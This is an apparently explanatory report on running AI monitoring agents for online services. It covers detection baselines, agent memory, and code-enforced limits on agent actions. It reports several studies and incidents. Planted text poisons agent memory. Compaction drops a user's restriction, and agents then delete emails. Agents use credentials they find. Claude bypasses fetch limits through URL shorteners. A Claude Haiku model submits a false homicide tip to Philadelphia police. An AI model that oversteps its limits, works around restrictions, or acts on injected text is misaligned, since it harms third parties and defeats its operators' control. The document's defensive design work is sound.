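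In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) reused these tasks but streamed the logs to the model live. They tested two open-weight Qwen models in four set-ups. One agent read all the logs before answering. Another could answer after any chunk of logs, and a third could also skip chunks it judged unimportant. The fourth, asynchronous agent kept reading new logs while a parallel process reasoned about earlier ones.

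| Agent | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: correct | Share of events read before answering | Qwen3.5-9B: correct | Share of events read before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything first | 61.8% | 100% | 47.1% | 100% |
| May answer early | 47.1% | 59% | 44.1% | 61% |
| May also skip chunks | 26.5% | 66% | 8.8% | 78% |
| Asynchronous | 55.9% | 55% | 41.2% | 45% |

With the larger model, the asynchronous agent answered after about half the events and solved 19 of 34 tasks, compared with 21 for the agent that read every event. It also needed fewer than half as many computation steps. The two-task difference is too small to show whether answering earlier reduced accuracy.

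Even the best agent missed 13 of the 34 faults, and all these results depended on an extra paragraph in the prompt that told the model to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short. Without those instructions, the larger model spent so long on unrelated oddities that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. Needing them removes much of the reason for using a model, because a team that knows it is looking for memory leaks can write a rule for memory use.

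Newer results favour combining rules with a model. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had ten methods operate live applications while about 60 faults arrived over an hour. The same 44 fixed alerting rules raised the alarms for every method, and the benchmark started each agent every two minutes. A method earned credit for linking alarms to a fault, then for locating the cause, then for repairing it. Keep-agent scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. It uses a rule engine to group the alarms and calls a model once per run to diagnose them and plan repairs. A rule-based runbook with no model came second with 33.5. Agents that used the same model as Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5, but made many tool calls of their own scored at most 25.6 and used about eight to ten times as many tokens.

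The runbook linked alarms to faults after a median of 167 seconds and Keep-agent after 188, so the model did not speed up detection. Only one of the two models tested improved the diagnosis. With the other, GPT-5.6 Luna, Keep-agent scored 31.3, below the runbook. Both models are inexpensive, and a stronger one might do better. Grouping alarms by cause was also hard in the benchmark, because between 39% and 76% of alerts, depending on the application, were compatible with more than one active fault.

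*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) directly compared a simple detector with model judges on a related task, finding transcripts in which an agent had wrongly reported success. When each method could flag 10% of the transcripts, the detector, which used their structure, found 72% of the false successes, and the strongest model judge found 13%. The detector was also 3,364 times faster, although half of its flags were false alarms. Each method found some cases that the other missed, which supports using a model as a second check.

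#### Reproducibility

A script gives the same result every time it runs on the same data, so the team can test it before deployment, and an auditor can later work out why it raised no alarm at 03:00 on a particular night. A model may answer differently on a second attempt, and its provider may withdraw the version the team used. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026), which uses several model-based analysers to find anomalies, acknowledges that reproducing its results depends on continued access to the hosted models. Saved inputs and outputs show what the model answered, but once that version is withdrawn, nobody can test how it would have responded to slightly different data.

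A model can also help by writing the detector, without reading the live data. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write a short Python program and revise it about 100 times in a one-hour session. The model tested each version on artificial anomalies that a fixed test program had inserted into healthy data. Berghaus ran one session for single metrics and another for groups of metrics. The finished detectors describe the rhythm of a stretch of readings and measure how much it differs from normal stretches, so they can catch a frozen sensor or a cycle at the wrong time of day even when every value is within its usual range.

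These two programs led the established TSB-AD benchmark, ahead of neural networks trained for the task, and they run on an ordinary processor without any model. On a second benchmark, an older clustering method was more precise for single metrics. The detector is reproducible, and engineers can read its code before approving it. But the artificial anomalies are based on somebody's guess about what faults look like. The team also can't tell from a benchmark score how many false alarms to expect each month, so it would still have to set the limit on its own data.

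#### Anomalies of meaning

Some faults don't show up in metrics. For example, a log line may show that the payment service is using last year's tax table, while the error rate and response times stay the same. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in IT operations, note that older machine-learning methods need engineers to extract useful features from logs first, and often perform worse after small software changes. A language model can read the log line directly and recognise that an old tax table is a problem.

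Reading every log line this way would be slow, and it would expose the detector to text written by outsiders. Software can narrow the search by reducing each log line to a template, the fixed wording without the variable values, and passing only unfamiliar templates to the model. The tax-table message would reach the model if it had never appeared before. The filter would miss a familiar message in the wrong context, so the model could also read a small daily sample of log lines.

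Bilal and colleagues argue that language models should complement older diagnostic methods without masking or replacing them. In the 200-metric service, scripts therefore raise the alarms that can lead to action. The model may add findings to the report queue, but it should not be able to cancel a script's alarm or change its severity. If the model misses a problem or follows malicious instructions in a log line, the numerical alarms still arrive.

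### When the baseline learns the fault

A rolling baseline includes recent faults, which can make the detector less sensitive. For example, the insurer's 1.9% reading at 14:00 becomes one of the 720 readings used to set the limits for the next 30 days. The mean barely moves, but sigma rises from 0.02 to 0.066 percentage points, which raises the 3σ limit from 0.26% to 0.40%. If the errors had lasted a whole day, the limit would have risen to 1.17%.

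A 3σ limit based on a rolling mean and sigma can miss a slow fault entirely. Suppose a leak raises a metric by the same amount every hour. After a month, when the rise fills the rolling window, the latest reading is above the mean by half the month's total rise. But the rise also increases sigma to at least the total divided by √12, so from then on the trend alone can't lift a reading more than √12 / 2, or about 1.73, sigmas above the mean, however steep it is. A rise of more than about one original sigma a day would cross the limit in its first week or so, before it filled the window, but a slower one may never cross it.

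If the insurer's error rate grew by 0.002 percentage points a day, it would reach 0.56% after six months, nearly three times its starting level. That reading would be only about 1.1σ above the rolling mean. The drift rules would detect this leak because most readings would be above the rolling mean, but they could also miss much slower leaks.

The remedy is to calculate the mean and sigma from a few weeks that engineers have checked and found healthy, then keep both fixed. Against the original baseline, the same 0.56% is 18 sigmas too high. NIST advises against changing control limits often, because control charts are meant to compare the present with the past. It accepts a change when the process itself has changed, or when at least 30 new readings from an unchanged process allow a better estimate.

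AWS's *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* argues against fixed baselines for AI agents' behaviour, warning that one frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. The same objection applies to a growing online service, where a queue length that was alarming in January may be normal by June.

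A monitor can use both baselines. The rolling one catches sudden changes, and once a week the script compares each metric's average for the past seven days with the frozen reference. An average of 168 readings is much steadier than a single reading, so even a one-sigma difference stands out. This check would find the insurer's leak in about two weeks. An engineer then decides whether the change has a legitimate cause, such as a new release, and either approves a new reference period or investigates. Readings from confirmed incidents stay out of both baselines.

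Those decisions belong in a version-controlled file that the agent cannot edit, with the reference dates, the mean, sigma and limits for each metric, and the name of whoever approved them. The configuration in Anthropic's course is under version control but specifies only a "rolling_30d" baseline, so its history doesn't show the limit in force at a given hour. The course's script prints the mean and sigma when it raises an alarm. It should also save them when it doesn't, because an investigator may need to know why a fault raised no alarm.

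The course also uses dismissed alarms to tune the bands. This reduces noise, but an engineer who keeps dismissing early signs of a slow fault will gradually widen the bands until the detector misses it. Before accepting a wider band, the team can test it on recorded data from past incidents and reject it if the detector would miss any it previously caught.

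## What the agent remembers between runs

A detector's baseline is a kind of memory that a script can recompute from old readings. The text notes an agent writes for its later runs cannot be recomputed, and a wrong note can mislead every later investigation that retrieves it.

### The life of one note

Shah and Kathrotia divide persistent memory into three kinds of record. Episodic records describe past events, such as an outage in May and the rollback that ended it. Semantic records state facts, such as how many requests a database accepts per second. Procedural records describe how to do something, such as which logs to check first when payments fail.

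Suppose that on 3 May the 200-metric agent ends a run by writing: "Release 212 switched off caching on the order page and overloaded the stock database. Rollback fixed it." The harness saves this note with the date and run number. At the end of the month, a consolidation step merges it with notes on two similar incidents into "Caching changes overload the stock database." The merged note covers more cases, but it no longer shows that in one of the three incidents the agent only suspected the cache.

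In June, the error rate rises again. The harness searches the memory store for notes that resemble the alarm in wording or meaning and adds the best few matches to the prompt. The model checks the cache settings first and finds the fault in two queries. In August, the team installs a stock database that can handle the full load. The note is now wrong and should expire, but the agent will keep retrieving it unless something removes it.

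### Untrusted text saved as fact

If an agent saves a claim that an attacker planted in a log, the claim can mislead later runs that never read the log. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which text gets into an agent's memory, and nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and architecture that let attackers exploit those channels.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that remember facts about their users. It used 700 pairs, each matching a document from one of 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with a false statement for the assistant to save. GPT-5.5 saved the false statement in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 cases aimed at an agent's actions. When an assistant retrieved a false memory in a later session, it took the action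 the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

The researchers measured saving, retrieval and use separately, so none of these figures is the success rate of a full attack. They reported a full-attack success rate of 41.0 to 73.9% for attacks on the assistant's conversation when a separate program managed the memory. Some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but their effectiveness varied across models and against attackers who adapted. A monitoring agent saves facts about a service instead of a user, so its rates would differ.

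*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied web agents that keep transcripts of earlier tasks. In about 280 pairs of tasks, the agent's transcript of the first task contained a manipulated page, and the second task took place on another website. The attack's highest success rate was 32.5% of pairs, with GPT-5-mini, and it reached that rate only when the researchers also made the website unreliable, for instance by having it ignore some clicks. With a working website, the same attack succeeded in 3.6% of pairs. This result is worrying for monitoring agents, which do much of their work while systems are failing, although none of the agents tested completed even a fifth of its ordinary tasks.

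The matching control is a write gate, a check in the harness that decides whether to store a note. If a note's provenance labels mark any source as untrusted, the gate can refuse the note or hold it until an engineer approves it. Shah and Kathrotia also want the harness to record fingerprints of the source passages, the writer's identity and the result of any verification.

Monitoring agents have difficulty verifying a lesson before saving it. A coding agent can run a test first, although passing the test doesn't show that the lesson came from a safe source. A monitoring agent can rarely test an operations diagnosis this way. If errors stop after a rollback, the release may have caused them, or they may have been about to stop anyway.

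### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction replaces a long working text with a summary. It affects durable agents most, because their conversations last for weeks, but a long investigation can also trigger it within one run. The summary may describe the task correctly but leave out a restriction on how to do it.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) showed that compaction can omit a user's restrictions. In the study, a user asked an agent to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the compaction summary had left out the restriction.

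The researchers then placed 15 such constraints, one at a time, at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and research. The compactors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but results varied widely. Most of the models were small or open-weight, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew towards 100,000.

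The figure for real conversations is less alarming. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 coding sessions containing 269 user constraints and found that compaction kept about 81% of them. With a second judge model, the figure was 75.5%. But compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product from the files it has already written, but those files don't record prohibitions, which are a monitoring agent's most important instructions.

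Pinning stores constraints outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, list the constraints, and append the list after each compaction. This preserved 90.3% to 95.1% of them. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a buffer that the harness reinserts word for word after every compaction, and finds no measurable loss of usefulness. However, hostile text that claimed to replace the pinned policies raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%, because the model could not tell it from a genuine update.

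An agent may violate a constraint even when it can see it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction to the inbox agent after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For the 200-metric service, a rule such as "no rollbacks during the Friday payroll run" therefore belongs in the response tiers, where the harness enforces it. Pinning suits preferences that code cannot check, such as how much detail a report should include.

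A team can also avoid much of the rewriting by having the harness replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the rest of the text alone. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which coding agents solved as many tasks with this method as with summaries, at lower cost. If the harness does write a summary, it should still extract memories from the full transcript, so that an error in the summary doesn't become a stored fact.

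### Claims that lose their limits

Suppose an engineer decides that an alarm is safe to ignore, and a customer's ticket makes the same claim about another alarm. When the agent consolidates its memory, it could store both as "This alarm is safe to ignore." Both notes accurately record what was said, but they omit that only the engineer had the authority to decide. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this loss "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*.

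One study used 350 pairs of conversations built from 50 customer-service histories. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, while in the other the same claim came from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven models then wrote memories using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems such as Mem0 and LangMem.

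Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model. The remaining combination had none only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models saved 17.8% of unauthorised claims with too much authority, saved 8.2% with their limits intact, and left out 74.0%. They therefore removed the limits from about two-thirds of the unauthorised claims they saved.

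In the next test, models received the stored claims and a later task. When the memory did not indicate its source, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the memory's wording reduced this only to 40.5%. A separate authority label reduced it to 5.8%, and a label combined with the source's name reduced it to 2.7%.

In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message that supported each memory, and ordinary code assigned a label according to who had sent it. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none. The agent completed about as many authorised tasks with labels (140 of 350) as without (139). The labels could not restore the many useful facts that consolidation had left out.

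The acting model still had to interpret these labels as text, and GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases even when a memory that did not name its source was correctly labelled. The harness should therefore enforce the labels. A monitoring agent also needs different categories, because in the benchmark no tool result can authorise anything, and nearly everything a monitoring agent learns comes from tools. For the 200-metric service, the labels could separate engineers' decisions, measured readings, the agent's own inferences and text from outsiders. A measured reading could then support a diagnosis, but only an engineer's decision could lower an alarm's priority.

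### Notes that outlive the facts

Even a note that comes from a trusted source and keeps all its limits can become false when the service changes. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that remembers which tool works for each kind of task. Partway through, the working tool changed without notice. They ran 160 tasks with each of 50 random seeds. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded after the full reversal.

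| Memory | Simulated tools | Real file operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every note stays active | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Contradicted notes revoked | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Fixed programs made the decisions in these tests, so the results show how much harm stale notes do to an agent that follows them. A language model might notice that a note had stopped working. In a separate test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% when every note stayed active and 89.0% with either revocation or overwriting the old value. Overwriting is enough when the new fact arrives explicitly, but revocation helps when the agent has to infer the change from failures.

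TEPA gives each note a key that identifies its subject, and counts the observations that support it (s) and contradict it (f). It then estimates how likely the note is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system revokes a note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A note with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions to fall that far, so the system also revokes a note if fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes succeeded. This second rule can apply after three outcomes. The system moves revoked notes to an archive, where the agent no longer retrieves them but an auditor can still read them.

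A monitoring agent can defeat this mechanism if it has a note to ignore an alarm, because it may stop investigating that alarm and never collect the evidence that would contradict the note. Such notes need an expiry date even if nothing has contradicted them. As with runbooks, the harness can also revoke them when a system they mention changes. It can make the agent investigate a random sample of the alarms it would otherwise dismiss.

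When a note is revoked or expires, the agent should stop retrieving it, but the harness should keep its old versions. If the harness stores every change as a new version, an investigator can later find the exact wording the model received on a given night.

### Springdrift, a complete design

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that combines several of these controls and runs for weeks. The agent does research, writes code and answers email, but a monitoring agent could use the same memory design. The memory has ten stores, including a narrative of past work, a set of facts, and a collection of cases that each record a problem, the attempted solution and the outcome. The software only adds lines to these stores. It works out the current state by replaying the lines in order, so an auditor can trace any fact to the cycle of work that created it. By default, it also saves a snapshot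 of everything to Git, a version-control system, every five minutes.

After each cycle, a separate process writes a reflection on what worked and what failed, then converts it into records that must fit a fixed format. The software retrieves at most four past cases at a time. Each fact has a confidence value c₀, which shrinks with its age t:

c(t) = c₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is 30 days by default. A saved fact's confidence of 0.9 therefore falls to 0.45 after 30 days and to about 0.11 after 90. The software applies the formula when it reads a fact and leaves the stored value unchanged.

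Using a single half-life for confidence in every fact is crude, because a database's request limit may hold for years while "the backup is running late" is true for one night. Periodic housekeeping merges near-identical cases and removes old failures that contain no lesson. When two facts share a key, housekeeping keeps the one with the higher confidence. It must compare the values after decay, or it would keep an old fact saved at 0.9 over a new one saved at 0.6.

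The evaluation covers one copy of the system with one operator over 23 days, and the system ran on 19 of them. Brady reconstructed a 56-second cycle from the logs, with its six model calls and five tool calls. The agent also found a flaw in its own harness: a helper agent could insert text into the main loop as if the operator had typed it. But Brady chose five such episodes as illustrations from 98 candidate log entries and did not measure how often the agent's self-diagnoses were wrong.

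A retrieval test used 800 artificial cases and 200 queries. On average, 95.6% of the top four results were relevant when the system searched by both wording and meaning, compared with 92.0% for meaning alone. The test counted shared keywords as part of relevance, which favoured the combined search. Brady didn't test a version with parts of the memory removed, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the memory improved the agent's work. The trial was also shorter than one half-life, so no fact lost half its confidence. The evidence that the design is auditable is much stronger than the evidence that it handles old facts well.

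### A harmless alarm that stops being harmless

At 02:00 on 12 March, the payment queue of the 200-metric service rises above its 3σ limit. The agent finds that the nightly backup is slowing the database. The on-call engineer replies, "Harmless while the backup runs on the main database. We're moving it on 1 April." The agent saves a note, which the end-of-month consolidation shortens to "Night-time payment queue alarms are harmless." The team moves the backup as planned.

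At 02:00 on 9 June, a security certificate expires and payments start to fail. The queue grows, and the script raises a 3σ alarm. The model retrieves the note and files a low-priority report that describes the alarm as known and harmless. Nobody reads it until 08:30, after six and a half hours of failed payments.

A different control could have stopped the note at each stage:

| Stage | What goes wrong | Control |
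|---|---|---|
| Writing, 12 March | The agent saves the exception as free text | The write gate requires a metric, a condition, an end date and an engineer's approval for any note that could quiet an alarm |
| Consolidation, 31 March | The summary drops the condition and the date | Code copies these fields and the authority label unchanged, and the model may rewrite only the description |
| The backup moves, 1 April | Nothing connects the move to the note | The note names the backup job, so a change to that job revokes it |
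| Expiry, 11 April | The note has no end date of its own | A default limit of 30 days removes it from retrieval |
| Recall, 9 June | The old note resembles the new alarm | The harness checks the condition and finds no backup running on the main database |
| Report, 9 June | The model lowers the alarm's priority | The harness keeps the script's severity and alerts the on-call engineer |

The last control is the most valuable because it works even if the note is wrong for a reason nobody foresaw. But with this control, the backup would wake an engineer every night between 12 March and 1 April, and the team would soon want an exception. They can put it in the detector's configuration, limited to this metric between 02:00 and 03:00, until 1 April. The script would then apply the exception exactly as written, and the agent would not need to remember it.

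### The case for no memory

A team can avoid most of these failures by running the agent without memory, which also makes it easier to confine and audit. Memory adds little when the current data already contains the answer. In a test by Zhou and colleagues in which users changed their preferences, the overall success rates of the best version of TEPA and an agent without memory differed by 0.2 percentage points.

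An agent without memory repeats its work and its mistakes. It would investigate the backup alarm from scratch every night and could reach a different conclusion each time. If an engineer corrected it on Monday for blaming a release, it could blame the same release again on Tuesday. In the simulated tool tests, notes helped as long as the tools stayed the same, so an agent loses the most by forgetting when it monitors a stable service.

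Anthropic's course keeps some of the benefit without a private memory. Its monitoring runs are stateless, but when Claude handles an incident in a team's chat channel, it records it in a version-controlled lessons file that later investigations can use. When the team ships a fix, it also adds a test based on the incident. For the insurer, the test gives a coding agent the request that led to the faulty release and fails if the agent removes the cache again.

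If an engineer must approve every change to the lessons file, they can reject bad lessons before the agent uses them, and the file's history shows which lessons were in force on any night. A reviewer can still approve a bad lesson, and nobody will check hundreds of them carefully, so the file has to stay short. For the 200-metric service, the team could sensibly start with stateless runs, counters in the control store and a reviewed lessons file. They could add searchable notes later if recorded incidents show that the notes shorten investigations, and should label them as the agent's inferences.

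## Permissions and limits on action

A team can forbid an action in the agent's prompt or in ordinary code. The model will usually follow a prompt rule such as "never submit a form", while code can refuse every form submission, whatever the model decides. A prompt can cover matters of judgement that code cannot recognise, such as whether a message would alarm a customer. But a prompt rule fails if the model misreads it, compaction drops it, or something happens that its writer didn't foresee. In July 2026, a gap of this kind left an Anthropic model free to send the police a false tip about a murder.

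### The Philadelphia police tip

In an automated Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model used the form to submit a false tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic noted that the page did not describe a perpetrator.

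The model's instructions, which ABC News quotes from Anthropic's report, banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any destructive submission, but not submitting forms in general. Most people would see that a false murder tip does harm, but a model could decide that a polite message is harmless and therefore not "destructive".

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

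A read-only web gateway, a server that all of the agent's web traffic has to pass through, would have blocked the submission. A browser normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form like this one with a POST request, so the gateway allows the first and rejects the second. The model could still have opened the page and written the tip, but the gateway would have returned an error and logged the attempt that night. It would not have needed a rule about police forms, because it blocks everything except reading.

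The gateway works only if the agent has no other connection to the internet. It must also decrypt the traffic, because encryption hides the type of request. Some sites change data in response to a GET request, such as a click on an unsubscribe link, and others use POST for harmless searches. The gateway would also have stopped some of the harmless tasks that the test was meant to produce. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose a broader limit and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

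### Written rules with nothing behind them

In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), Yan extracted security rules from 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that 84 to 96% of the rules had no matching control, meaning a documented, built-in control that covers the whole rule without extra programming. The share depends on how closely the control has to match.

Claude Code can enforce the rule "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases software. It can't enforce "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" this way, because the permission system checks the command but has no information about the reason for running it. Developers can't reliably tell from a rule's wording whether a permission setting can enforce it, and they get no feedback either way.

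Some of these rules may be enforced by a team's own script, and others may be covered by an existing control that the team never switched on. The extraction method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files. The team running the 200-metric service should write next to each prohibition in the prompt which control enforces it, because a prohibition without a control depends entirely on the agent following it.

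Advice still has some effect. Yan cites earlier work in which deleting one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tried to compare a one-page rules file with a gate, a filter that used no model and blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. Three coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to break the rules, for example by using a forbidden route after their request through the approved one was denied. Behind the gate, they tried to break the rules in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests.

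Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file helped. Because of an error in the test script, Dhuri also never ran the agents on the mock service with the rules file but without the gate. When agents had no gate and an unrelated file of the same length instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the mock service in seven of 45 runs.

The rules file also made some results worse, because its instruction to add protection against repeated requests conflicted on these tasks with its instruction to do exactly what the task asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the first instruction, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. A long list of prohibitions in a monitoring agent's prompt could contain similar conflicts, so it is better to enforce rules in code where possible and leave them out of the prompt.

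### An identity of its own, with read-only access

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its job requires. This is impossible if the agent logs in with an engineer's account, because it has all of the engineer's permissions. If the agent has its own account, the team can give it fewer permissions, revoke its access without locking anyone out, and distinguish its actions from a person's in the logs.

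The agent's account should start with read-only permission. The database or cloud provider then rejects forbidden changes itself, so the limit holds even if the harness has a bug. AWS advises customers to permit individual operations, such as fetching metric data, instead of everything a service offers. A policy can also restrict the agent to one region, to resources whose names begin with "production-", or to resources with a certain tag. A tag-based limit depends on controlling who can edit tags, because anyone who adds the tag to a database gives the agent access to it.

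The 200-metric agent has to start a rollback, but its account does not need permission to change the live release. The runbook can run under a separate account with that permission, so the agent needs permission only to start the runbook. An attacker who takes over the agent can then trigger a rollback but cannot deploy their own code.

The agent's account must also be unable to change the agent's rules. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) gives a simple test, which is to try changing the settings once with a person's credential and once with the agent's. Only the person's credential should work.

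### Allowlists of tools and destinations

A list of forbidden actions is always incomplete. If the harness blocks the command that deletes a file, the agent can write a short program that deletes it. An allowlist avoids this by refusing every action the team has not approved. In its agent's deployment guide, AWS recommends enabling only selected read-only tools from any outside tool server.

An allowlist of tools limits what the model can call, but an allowed tool may start other programs. A general command line, for example, counts as one tool but lets the agent do nearly everything the computer can do. The operating system can close this gap by restricting the agent's whole process, including any program it starts. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) includes a control of this type, enforced by the kernel. All the controls successfully distributed in the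 study were written as code and took effect at or near the point where the agent executes commands.

The network destinations an agent may reach need their own list. The 200-metric agent needs to reach only the metrics store, the log search, the release system, the report queue and the model provider.

Models sometimes try to get around such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude bypassing limits in its fetch tool with URL shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one. A gateway should therefore refuse the shortener and check the address again after every redirect. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it reported "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. Repeated refusals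 in the gateway's log therefore merit a separate alert.

When several lists and approval rules apply to one action, their order matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* puts prohibitions first and lets no later layer turn a refusal into permission. Otherwise, a script added to approve routine actions could also approve a forbidden one. The paper reports that its own harness does not yet decide every refusal first, so teams should test the order in whatever harness they use.

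### Checks on each call's arguments

Permission to use a tool does not by itself limit how the agent uses it. A rollback tool, for example, might accept the name of any service and the number of any release. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could see, but none checked the values in each call by default.

Progent checks every tool call an agent makes. A language model drafts rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary code applies them to each call. The model may propose new rules as the work goes on. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones blocked. If they would, the change needs approval, so the model can do the tedious work of writing rules but can't widen its own permissions.

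Suppose the 200-metric service is running release 212. The team lets the agent roll back only the order service, only to the previous release, and only within an hour of a new release. It also limits the agent's log searches to the past seven days.

| Attempted call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back the order service to 211, eight minutes after 212 went live | Permitted | Meets every condition |
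| Roll back the order service to 198 | Refused | 198 is not the previous release |
| Roll back the payment service | Refused | The rule names only the order service |
| Roll back the order service to 211, three days after 212 went live | Refused | The hour has passed |
| Search two years of logs | Refused | The limit is seven days |

The harness must get the release number and time from the release system. If it took them from the model's output, an injected log line could supply false values.

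These checks do not assess whether a permitted action is wise, so a flood of faulty requests just after a release could still trigger an unnecessary rollback. But they ensure that the worst result is a return to the previous version of one service.

### Credentials and approvals that run out

An agent might use any credential it finds. In Dhuri's test, the agent OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found an access token in the project's files and used it in all five runs that lacked the rules file. Dhuri's harness had also left the keys of four AI companies where every agent could read them, and in one run the agent printed all four. No agent used another company's key, but anyone with access to the transcript could have read the printed keys.

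Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a leak. If the 200-metric agent receives a token that lasts ten minutes and can only search logs, any copy in an old transcript will have expired. Keeping the token out of the model's context is safer still. The model outputs a request for a log search, the harness checks the request, and a gateway adds the token when it forwards the request to the log system.

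An approval also needs limits. Suppose an engineer approves "roll back to the previous release" while the faulty release 212 is live. Before the agent acts, a colleague deploys a fix as release 213. The previous release is now 212, so the agent would restore the fault. The approval should therefore name the exact change, from 212 to 211, and expire after a few minutes. The harness can then check whether 212 is still live and refuse the rollback if it isn't.

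An approval should also be valid for only one execution. Retries make this hard to enforce. If the release system carries out the rollback but its reply gets lost, the agent may assume that the attempt failed and try again. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which one approval led to several executions because each retry received a new single-use token and nobody was counting how often the approval itself had been used.

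The system that issues the tokens should mark an approval as used in the control store before it releases a token, then refuse any further request under that approval. If the first attempt failed, the engineer has to approve again. That takes a few minutes, but an unwanted second rollback could do more harm than the delay.

### Caps on calls and money

A cap on the number of tool calls also limits a run's cost, which grows faster than the number of calls. Each time the model chooses another call, it reads the whole investigation so far. If every result adds g tokens, the total it has read after N calls is:

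g × N(N + 1) / 2

With 2,000 tokens per result, the model reads 420,000 tokens over 20 calls and 1.64 million over 40. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the run costs $1.26 with 20 calls and $4.92 with 40, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the cost. Many providers charge less for text the model has recently read, which narrows the difference.

False alarms at three sigma would start about 170 runs a month for the 200-metric service. These runs would cost about $215 in total at 20 calls each, or about $835 at 40 calls each. A monthly budget of $400 would easily cover the 20-call runs but would run out after two weeks with 40-call runs, so the team needs to set the call cap and the monthly budget together.

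Overlapping runs can exceed a monthly spending cap. If $2 remains, two runs may both check the budget before either spends anything, then spend $2 each. To prevent this, the harness reserves the highest possible cost of a model call before making it, then returns whatever the call did not use. The harness can calculate this amount in advance because it can count the input tokens and limit the length of the answer.

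Agents also need limits on how much they read. A search through months of logs can slow the database that the service depends on, and some providers charge by the amount of data searched. The team can limit the time range and running time of each search, and the number of searches per run.

An attacker could use up the budget by causing a stream of minor alarms before a serious attack. To prevent this, the team can reserve part of the budget for the highest-severity alarms. When the budget runs out, the model stops but the detector keeps running, and its alarms go straight to the on-call engineer.

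### Response tiers

All these limits can depend on how serious the alarm is. Anthropic's course sets them in a short configuration file with three tiers:

| Alarm | Action in the file | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading above 1σ | Log | Nothing, because the script only records the reading |
| Reading above 2σ, or a slow drift | Diagnose | Read and search files, and view the records of automated builds and tests |
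| Reading above 3σ | Propose | Open a pull request or start the rollback runbook |

In the insurer example, the scheduled job that runs the detection script looks up the alarm's tier in this file. It then starts Claude with an allowlist of two commands, one for opening a pull request and one for triggering the runbook that rolls back the faulty release.

Claude has no command to raise the older system's request limit or edit the live website, and separate settings deny it access to production. If the error rate had been 0.25%, or 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, Claude could have made the same diagnosis but could not have started the rollback. The faulty release would have stayed live until an engineer acted on the report.

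"Propose" is a misleading name for the top tier because, although a pull request is a proposal, the rollback takes effect at once. People approved the runbook in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which the agent would use it. Anyone who reads only the tier names could conclude that the agent never changes the live service.

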